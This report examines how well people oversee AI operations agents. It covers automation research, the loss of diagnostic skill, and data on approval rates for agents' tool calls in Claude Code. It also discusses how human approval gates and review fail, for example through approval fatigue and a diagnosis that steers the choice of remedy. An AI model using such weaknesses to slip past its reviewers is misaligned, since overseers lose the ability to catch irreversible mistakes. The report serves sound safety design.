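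A short report could give the suspected cause, how much of the problem it explains ("4 of 20 gigabytes an hour") and what the agent did not check, with a link to the rest. The figures should link to the monitoring data so that the engineer can check them. A stated confidence of 90% helps only if someone has compared the agent's past confidence with how often it was right, which requires many incidents with known causes.

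The finding about handoffs applies more easily to AI agents. An agent that runs into trouble and hands the incident to a sleeping engineer is forcing a handoff. The agent would do better to keep collecting data and hold the situation steady with a mild, reversible step, such as slight throttling, until the engineer has read the report and says they are ready.

The other approach is to leave people some of the work so that they stay active, as Kaber and Endsley recommend. But in their experiment, students who planned jointly with the computer completed fewer tasks than students who planned alone and let the computer help carry out the plan. Letting the computer carry out the actions also has a drawback. Endsley and Kaber (1999) report in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that people who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered less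 well when the automation failed.

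## Is it safer to automate the diagnosis than the remedy?

People understand less of what a system is doing when automation does the work for them, so it should matter which part of the work they keep. An operator who lets an agent diagnose the shop's full disk, but leaves the choice of remedy to an engineer, hopes the engineer will stay alert enough to notice a wrong diagnosis and will still be able to take over if the agent stops working. Researchers have tested these hopes by giving some people automation that only informs them and others automation that recommends an action or carries it out.

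### Status displays and command displays

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a loss of control, but pilots have to respond to them in nearly opposite ways. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used this problem to compare two kinds of automated aid. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond. Both displays were sometimes wrong.

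Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without one when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information harmed performance more with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that pilots mainly went wrong by following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

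For the shop's disk, a status display would show that the replica has stopped reading the log, and a command display would also show an instruction to disconnect it. Sarter and Schroeder's result supports using the status display unless the aid is always right.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found much the same in a simulated military targeting task. One aid only supplied information, while the other three gave increasing help with the decision. All four improved performance when they were right, but when the aids were wrong, people made less accurate decisions than they did unaided. Manzey and colleagues report that this drop was largest when the aid recommended a specific best choice.

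Both experiments therefore support preferring automation that informs over automation that recommends. But in both, wrong information did harm even without a recommendation.

### One wrong diagnosis in nineteen

Manzey and colleagues studied that harm more closely. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, pressure and three other conditions automatically, but its valves and sensors sometimes failed. When an alarm went off, the student had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred, order the right repair and, for the minute the repair took, control the system by hand to keep the air breathable.

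The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. Of the other three, one had an aid that named the fault, one had an aid that also listed the actions to take, and one had an aid that named the fault and then did everything itself once the student confirmed. All the students worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got the 19th wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

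| Aid | Time to order the right repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fault | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also lists the actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carries them out | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

The times cover the blocks in which students had an aid. Students with any of the three aids diagnosed almost 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without one. The aid that did the most also helped the most, partly because students confirmed its diagnoses faster and skipped some of the more laborious checks.

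The 19th fault cancelled that advantage. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed it correctly, while 18 of the 42 with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Leaving the choice of remedy to the student gave no visible protection. Students followed the wrong diagnosis 7 percentage points more often with the aid that only named the fault than with the one that did everything. With only 14 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 29 points less often to 43 points more often, so the experiment can't rule out some protection.

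Carelessness explains only some of these mistakes. Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the aid's mistake slowed down when the figures didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the 11 looked at the readings without taking them in.

The final block tested whether students could still manage without the aid. Students whose aid had only named the fault or listed the actions kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, as one would expect after several hours of practice. Students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than in the first block. This effect was weak and limited to controlling the system. All three groups became faster at diagnosing faults by hand.

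An earlier experiment on a version of the same simulation found the opposite. According to Manzey and colleagues, Lorenz and others reported in 2002 that people were better at taking over after using an aid that acted on its own unless they vetoed it, and that they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. That aid always waited for a fixed period before acting, so people gained nothing by hurrying and may have used the time to check. The students in the later experiment could finish sooner by confirming sooner. The time an aid gives people to check may therefore matter as much as the number of steps it performs.

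### Choosing an action and carrying it out

The experiments on icing and targeting stopped at recommendations, and the life-support aids added execution only on top of a recommendation. The box-clearing experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* separated choosing from doing. Endsley and Kaber divided the work into monitoring the screen, planning (generating possible strategies), selecting one and carrying it out, and gave each part to the student, the computer or both. Five of the ten arrangements were:

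| Arrangement | Who plans | Who selects | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Student | Student | Student |
| Action support | Student | Student | Both |
| Batch processing | Student | Student | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In normal conditions, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they made all the decisions and the computer helped with the execution or took it over. They dealt with fewer when the computer helped with planning or selecting. By this measure, execution was the best stage to automate, although the usual advice would leave it to the person.

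Kaber and Endsley found that when the automation failed, students who had been using batch processing or automated decision making took longest to recover and then dealt with the fewest boxes by hand. In both arrangements, students lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think this drew their attention to future boxes and away from what was happening at the time, including the failure. Students recovered better when they still had a part in carrying out each action.

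The results for situation awareness don't fit a simple rule either. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer selected the action, alone or jointly with them, than when they selected it themselves under manual control or with other kinds of help. They also reported less workload. Kaber and Endsley argue that selecting actions, on top of planning and monitoring, left students too little time to look at the boxes. In the navigation experiment described earlier, however, people who left the decisions to an expert system understood less. Drivers choosing a route have more time to think than students facing a screen of moving boxes.

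Batch processing is like having an engineer diagnose a fault and decide on a failover, then having an agent carry it out. If the agent fails halfway through, with one database partly promoted and the other partly demoted, an engineer who hasn't performed a failover by hand for a year will have trouble finishing it. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer normally handles one failover at a time, not a queue. The experiment also can't settle whether automating diagnosis is safe. The student and the computer shared the monitoring in every arrangement between fully manual and fully automatic, so the researchers never varied monitoring separately.

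A later flight experiment tested a division of work closer to the one the shop's operator has in mind. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified a target while the pilot kept control of the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Keeping control of the weapon seems to have made them more attentive, but a quick response to a monitoring task does not guarantee that a pilot would notice that the computer had picked the wrong target.

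### Eighteen experiments and the lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared two or more degrees of automation. Its results supported the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the effect is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works as intended, but worsens performance when it fails, because people have lost situation awareness.

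The meta-analysis combined these different experiments by ranking the arrangements within each one from least to most automated. This method cannot rank a high level of automated diagnosis against a low level of automated action, because nobody knows how many steps up in one equal a step up in the other. None of the 18 experiments compared two such arrangements.

The meta-analysis then ranked the results, giving two arrangements the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant, and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau:

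τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*P* − *T*₁)(*P* − *T*₂))

*P* is the number of pairs of arrangements. *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated arrangement did better, and *D* is the number in which it did worse. *T*₁ is the number of pairs tied on automation, and *T*₂ is the number tied on results. The life-support experiment compared three aids, so *P* = 3. After the aids were withdrawn, the group whose aid had done everything controlled the system worse than the other two groups, which tied. So *C* = 0, *D* = 2, *T*₁ = 0, *T*₂ = 1, and τ = −2/√(3 × 2) = −0.82.

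The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The improvement in routine performance is the strongest of these results. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the awareness result was only just significant. Five of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Because τ uses only ranks, the averages don't measure the size of the effects, so a small but consistent drop in performance counts as much as a disastrous one.

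The meta-analysis concluded that people become much more vulnerable to automation failures when automation goes beyond analysing information and also chooses an action. In the six experiments that compared these two levels of automation, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The meta-analysis advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people may have to take over.

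That −0.90 rests on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. One was the life-support experiment that produced the −0.82. In it, students whose aid had recommended actions did no worse after the failure than students whose aid had only named the fault. Students did worse when the aid had carried out the actions. The danger may therefore begin one stage later than the meta-analysis suggests. If so, an operator who worries about takeovers has good reason to keep engineers carrying out remedies, but less reason to forbid the agent from suggesting them.

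"Failure" in these averages also means only that the automation stopped working and people had to do the job by hand, as they would if the shop's agent went offline. The meta-analysis counted mistakes made by following wrong advice under situation awareness, where the evidence is weaker. When remedies are irreversible, a working agent that is wrong is more dangerous than one that has stopped, because an engineer at least knows when the agent is offline.

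### Do the results hold for experts?

Much of the evidence so far comes from students who learned a made-up task in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* argues that designers of complex workplaces should not rely on it. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. The experiments with professionals showed little sign of the lumberjack effect. One of them, with air traffic controllers, found no relationship between the degree of automation and any measure.

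*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) later challenged the lumberjack prediction more directly. Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, when it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear.

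Wickens and colleagues answered that this was not a proper test. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews work through their steps, but what failed in the experiment was a valve in the plant. The procedure system itself kept working. An automated assistant that works properly should help people cope with a broken valve, so the lack of harm is no surprise. They also pointed out that:

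- the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure
- the awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were, so an experienced operator could do well from general knowledge
- the crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation
- there may have been too few crews to detect a difference in how they handled the failure

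Jamieson and Skraaning replied to all of these points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still concluded that there is too little evidence to apply the lumberjack effect to complex work.

The objection about the valve is the strongest for an operator deciding whether to trust an agent's diagnosis. The nuclear study is reassuring about a reliable agent that follows a recovery procedure while the database malfunctions, but it provides little evidence about an agent that picks the wrong procedure.

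Jamieson and Skraaning are right that there is little evidence from professionals, but wrong advice can harm professionals' performance too. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, commercial pilots who received wrong commands performed worse than pilots with no aid. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists this experiment among those with professionals, but gives only its result for routine performance and omits the finding most relevant to safety. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation, but that their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect.

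Kaber, whose position paper prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's first objection, takes a middle view. By their account, he would keep the models despite their imprecise predictions because they are handy and designers have nothing better. He also wants researchers to refine them. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that decades of refinement haven't helped and that a model with poor predictions isn't handy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, they recall, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

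### When the diagnosis comes from an AI agent

None of these experiments tested an AI agent. Their aids followed fixed rules and displayed a short message, whereas an agent can write a page of argument, attach graphs and answer questions about them. This gives an engineer more evidence to check, but a fluent explanation may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Results from the nuclear simulator are a reason not to count on explanations. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. The benefit disappeared in an experiment where the automation carried out procedures, which is closer to what an agent does.

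It is also harder to separate informing from recommending with an agent. The message "audit records are filling the disk" is formally a diagnosis, but it suggests deleting them, just as naming the fault in the life-support system suggested one repair. An engineer who accepts the diagnosis has almost accepted the remedy. The operator may record that the agent has no part in choosing the action, but an agent without permission to choose can still influence the choice.

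The short report described earlier is closer to a neutral status display if it leaves open more than one possible cause. This gives up some of the speed that makes an agent attractive, so it makes more sense for faults whose likely remedies can't be undone than for a program that only needs a restart.

Whether a fallible diagnosis is better than none depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of the agent's diagnoses that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong diagnoses that the engineer follows, and *h* the share of faults that an engineer misdiagnoses alone. If engineers accept all the correct diagnoses, the agent reduces the number of wrong repairs when

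*e* × *f* < *h*

In the life-support experiment, *f* was 18/42, or 0.43, and *h* was about 0.09, so the aid would have been worth having as long as it was wrong less than about 21% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.43). That threshold doesn't apply to databases, where *h* is higher because even experienced engineers often misdiagnose unfamiliar faults. The threshold also depends on *f*, which probably rises when the engineer also finds the fault hard, as the unfamiliar icing conditions suggest, and falls when the agent is wrong often enough to make engineers suspicious. An operator can estimate *f*, *h* and the agent's error rate from rehearsals and past incidents, but should do so separately for faults where people are tempted to use an irreversible remedy. A student who ordered the wrong repair in the simulator could try another one, whereas a shop that deletes its only copy of the audit records can't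 undo the mistake.

Seeing the agent make mistakes can lower *f*. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 88 students used the most automated aid, and half of them saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. When it made a mistake at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early mistake also reduced their trust, which recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more thoroughly even after it had largely recovered. A rehearsal with a planted wrong diagnosis could therefore train engineers as well as test them. The experiment lasted only a few hours, so it doesn't show whether the effect would survive months of correct reports.

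Researchers usually schedule failures at random in these experiments, so participants can learn how often an aid is wrong but not when. Working engineers can learn both, because an agent's mistakes have patterns. An engineer who knows that agents tend to mistake disk errors for application faults can check the disk first, at least until a model update changes the pattern.

Leaving the remedy to an engineer adds some safety even when the engineer is not fully alert, because a read-only agent's wrong diagnosis does no damage to the database until a person acts on it. In the first life-support experiment, 24 of the 42 students with an aid did not act on its wrong diagnosis. That is a poor result for people who had trained for hours and been told to check, but an aid with permission to order repairs by itself would have ordered the wrong one all 42 times.

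## Do operators lose the skills they need to take over?

Leaving the remedy to an engineer is a safeguard only if the engineer can still recognise a wrong diagnosis and work without the agent. The students in the life-support experiment had last worked by hand about two hours before they lost their aid. An engineer at the shop might hand every diagnosis to an agent for two years before having to make one alone.

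### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants under automatic control. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. They need more skill than average to do this, but the automation now does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

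AI agents probably have the same effect. In SREGym, the stronger agents solved familiar kinds of faults two to four times as often as new ones. If an agent handles the familiar faults, the shop's engineers will see fewer incidents, and the ones they do see will be harder.

An engineer may be unprepared to take over because a skill has decayed through lack of use, because they never learned it, or because they have the skill but make less effort when an agent is usually there to help. Refresher practice should fix the first problem, but it won't fix the other two.

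Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls this failure to learn "never-skilling" and reserves "deskilling" for the decline of experts who stop practising.

### How quickly unused skills fade

A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and others combined 189 results from 53 articles on how much of a trained skill people lose when they stop using it. Right after training, the loss was close to zero. After more than a year without practice, it was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. People got worse at cognitive tasks more than physical ones, and lost more accuracy than speed.

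Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, later combined 111 results and found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to the time since training. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after 13 months.

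That last estimate covers procedures with a physical component, so it is only a rough guide to database work. If the pattern carries over, an engineer who hasn't done a failover in six months may still be fairly quick but make more mistakes, which a manager who only times the drills would miss.

These studies mostly concern people who stopped using a skill, whereas an engineer who supervises an agent still sees the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested sixteen airline pilots, who are in a similar position. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two ever practised without any automatic help with steering, but all sixteen still flew reasonably well by hand. During arrivals, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments.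 They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks than with flying by hand. Casner and colleagues took away the navigation computer and, without telling the pilots, disabled the warnings about faulty instruments. All but one pilot could still tune the older radio equipment. But in five of 32 cases the pilots missed an assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with about 730 feet for the misses during hand-flown arrivals. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures. Performance on these mental tasks was linked to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

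The experiment tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. The pilots had also practised the two kinds of skill unequally. Eleven sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practised with the older navigation equipment.

An older experiment avoids both problems. As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch and two others trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Well-learned steering skills held up surprisingly well, but the pilots had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and recognising abnormal situations.

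### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Direct evidence about professionals who work with AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians get worse without their AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a bowel examination. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, at random. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

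| Period | AI during the examination? | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the study is evidence that doctors made less effort, and it provides little evidence about whether their skills decayed.

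The drop has other possible explanations, several of which Budzyń and colleagues raise. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Most of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance. Doctors who did unusually well in the first period would also tend to do less well in the second anyway.

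The last row of the table also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation, because doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than before it arrived. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered both rates, but inattentive doctors could have too, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as generating hypotheses rather than giving a definitive result.

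A Norwegian trial has since tested whether any such effect lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

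The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks, because the experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it and so may never have relied on it enough to become dependent. An engineer whose agent solves most incidents has much more reason to rely on it.

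### Learning to debug with AI

Newcomers are a bigger worry than experts who get out of practice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

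How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who only asked about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who kept asking the AI to find or check their errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been people who preferred to work things out themselves. Still, repeatedly asking an AI what is wrong is close to what an on-call engineer does with a diagnostic agent.

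Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant and expected agents to cause a greater loss of skill, since users have to think less about what to ask. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

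All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. When the first versions were equally good, students who had used the agent did worse than those who hadn't. So an agent can leave people with a system that is easier to take over even though they understand it less. The experiment measured how well students knew one program, so it doesn't show whether using the agent made them worse programmers.

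*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI can improve people's immediate performance while their later performance without it stays flat or falls, depending on how they use it. But the paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure what people learn over an hour or two. Records of AI use at work cover far more people but don't show what they learned.

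### Does diagnosis fade faster than execution?

The pilot experiments and the 1998 meta-analysis suggest that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Running a failover is a mental skill because the engineer has to remember a series of commands, and Mengelkoch's pilots became worse at remembering steps in order. An engineer could therefore forget how to run a failover as quickly as how to recognize a stalled replica.

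More importantly, diagnostic skill is harder to replace than memory of a procedure, even if it doesn't fade faster. The shop can write a failover checklist, test it every three months and give it to whoever is on call, but it can't write one for a fault that nobody has seen. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial plants, where written procedures can't cover every possibility. Companies there trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

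Engineers may also get less practice at diagnosis than their workload suggests. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported finding and fixing bugs about as often with AI as without it, but stepping through code with a debugger less often and more often losing track of what their code was supposed to do. The same change could happen among on-call engineers without affecting the number of incidents they solve.

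This complicates the case for delegating diagnosis first. A read-only agent still can't delete the shop's orders, but engineers get less practice at diagnosis, which they need to check the agent, and are left with work that a checklist could largely cover. Their ability to catch wrong diagnoses may therefore weaken over the years, even if the agent's permissions never change. An operator who chooses this arrangement should plan from the start for engineers to diagnose some faults themselves.

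### Ways to stay in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, similarly propose that hospitals schedule work for doctors with the AI switched off, and track performance with and without AI separately. They argue that a shift in skills is not harmful in itself, as long as people keep the abilities they need when the AI is missing or misleading. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that return tasks to people in quiet periods, partly to limit the loss of skill.

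Manual practice has to be compulsory. Many airlines let pilots switch off automation to keep their skills sharp, yet only two of the 16 pilots in Casner's study ever switched all of it off.

Practice also has to be frequent enough. Suppose the shop has 60 incidents a year and six engineers, so each handles ten. If an agent takes over 54 of them, each engineer is left with one a year. If the shop reserves a third of those 54 for people, each engineer gets three more, or one incident every three months in total. That interval is slightly shorter than the four-month gap after which the skills of Mengelkoch's pilots had deteriorated. If working by hand adds 20 minutes to each of the 18 reserved incidents, customers wait an extra six hours a year. The shop can limit the harm by reserving daytime faults whose fixes can be undone.

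Failure drills let engineers practise without keeping customers waiting, and they can include rare faults. An engineer could practise on a test system like SREGym's. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so drills should teach general strategies for narrowing down a problem instead of set responses, though trainers can still use faults that are new to the trainee. Drills can also include a misleading agent. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes exercises in which students repaired AI-written code with deliberate bugs. The students said they had practised reading, tracing and repairing programs, but self-reports are weak evidence that they improved.

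Engineers can also commit to a hypothesis before they see the agent's. This guards against anchoring and gives them practice on real incidents. Allowing five minutes for each of the shop's 54 agent-handled incidents would give every engineer nine short exercises a year and add four and a half hours of delay in total. The agent could investigate during those minutes, and its report could open automatically when they end. Bainbridge noted that people who only follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves, and the programmers who fixed their own errors learned more than those who asked the AI to fix them. Neither point comes from a test of this method in operations.

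| Practice | If the agent is unavailable | If the agent is wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual incidents | Prepares engineers for common faults | Helps a little, by keeping diagnosis fresh | Slower recovery for real customers |
| Failure drills | Prepare engineers for rare faults too | Help most if they include wrong reports | Engineers' time and a realistic test system |
| Own hypothesis first | Prepares engineers to diagnose but not to repair | Gives them something to compare with the report | A few minutes per incident |

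An operator with little time could require a hypothesis for most incidents and run a full drill, including the repair, every few months.

### Google's case against preserving manual skills

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take the opposite position. They write that as AI takes over low-level mitigation, trying to preserve manual intervention skills artificially is "counterproductive". They want Google's engineers to stop responding directly to incidents and become architects of AI safety, who design guardrails, prepare the data for testing agents and govern what agents may do. Their main reason is that organisations using AI coding assistants are aiming for up to a fourfold increase in productivity, and people can't review or repair software at that pace.

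They are right about much of this. A guardrail, such as an account without delete permission, works even if every engineer is out of practice. "Manual intervention" may also mainly mean carrying out fixes by hand, which a tested tool or checklist can often make unnecessary. Making every engineer rehearse commands they will never type again would waste time.

The position is weaker when the agent is unavailable, because a guardrail can't repair a database. In an outage like the AWS one that took ChatGPT offline, a company could lose its agent and its database at the same time. Google can afford spare systems and specialists, but a small company may have only the engineer on call. Even at Google's L3, people handle new situations that need several steps. Bainbridge warned about this division of work.

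Guardrails can limit the damage when the agent is wrong, but only from dangers that somebody has foreseen. An engineer who has seen a failover to a lagging replica go wrong can easily write a rule that blocks it. Engineers have usually learned about such dangers by working on incidents, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how a newcomer without that experience would become a good architect.

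Google's testing of agents also depends on engineers who can diagnose incidents. To collect the expert-checked incident data, Google's system suggests which fix ended an incident, and an engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. An engineer who is out of practice could accept a wrong suggestion, and Google would then grade later agents against the mistake. To guard against this, engineers could diagnose a sample of incidents before they see any suggestion. This would also keep them in practice through real work, since Google needs the data anyway.

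## Does human approval prevent irreversible mistakes?

People catch many of the bad requests agents make, but they miss far too many for approval to be the only safeguard. Many operators let an agent investigate freely but require approval for destructive actions, expecting a person to refuse the bad requests. Even an engineer who has kept in practice still has to use that skill when the agent asks for permission to delete something. Usage records show how often people approve agents' requests, and experiments with planted bad requests show how often people refuse the ones they should.

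### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, the individual commands that agents send to their tools. Anthropic randomly sampled them from the traffic of customers who build on its models. It had its model Claude read each call in context and judge its risk, the agent's independence and any human involvement. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

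Both labels are rough. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper limits. A person involved "in some way" also may not have approved the call. People were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, which are harder to supervise, compared with 87% on the simplest.

Even a low rate of labelling mistakes can greatly distort a figure as small as 0.8%. If Claude wrongly labelled one in every 200 reversible actions irreversible, more than half of the actions it counted as irreversible would actually be reversible. It could also have missed many irreversible actions, because it usually can't tell from a single command whether a backup exists. Nor could it reliably tell live systems from tests. The two percentages also aren't enough to work out how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls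 a person had approved.

Anthropic also studied whole sessions of Claude Code, which by default asks before it acts. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them switched on full auto-approval, which removes the requests, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the agent starting to its stopping.)

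Experienced users may auto-approve more because they grow complacent as the agent keeps succeeding. Anthropic suggests instead that they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which supports Anthropic's explanation, but only weakly. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default setting they never liked. Deciding between the two explanations would require counting how many harmful actions experienced users stop in time.

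### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests. But careful reviewers would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

The approval rate does not show how many harmful requests people stop. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and people refuse 70, for an approval rate of 93%. Those refusals could include all ten harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, or 70 harmless requests and no harmful ones. If people refused at random, they would stop 7% of the harmful requests on average, and about nine of the ten would pass.

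To tell these cases apart, an operator needs to know what share of harmful requests people approve and what share of harmless requests they approve. Someone who doesn't know what the reviewer decided has to judge which requests were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten harmful requests, too few for a precise estimate, so planting harmful requests in a rehearsal where approving them has no effect is more efficient.

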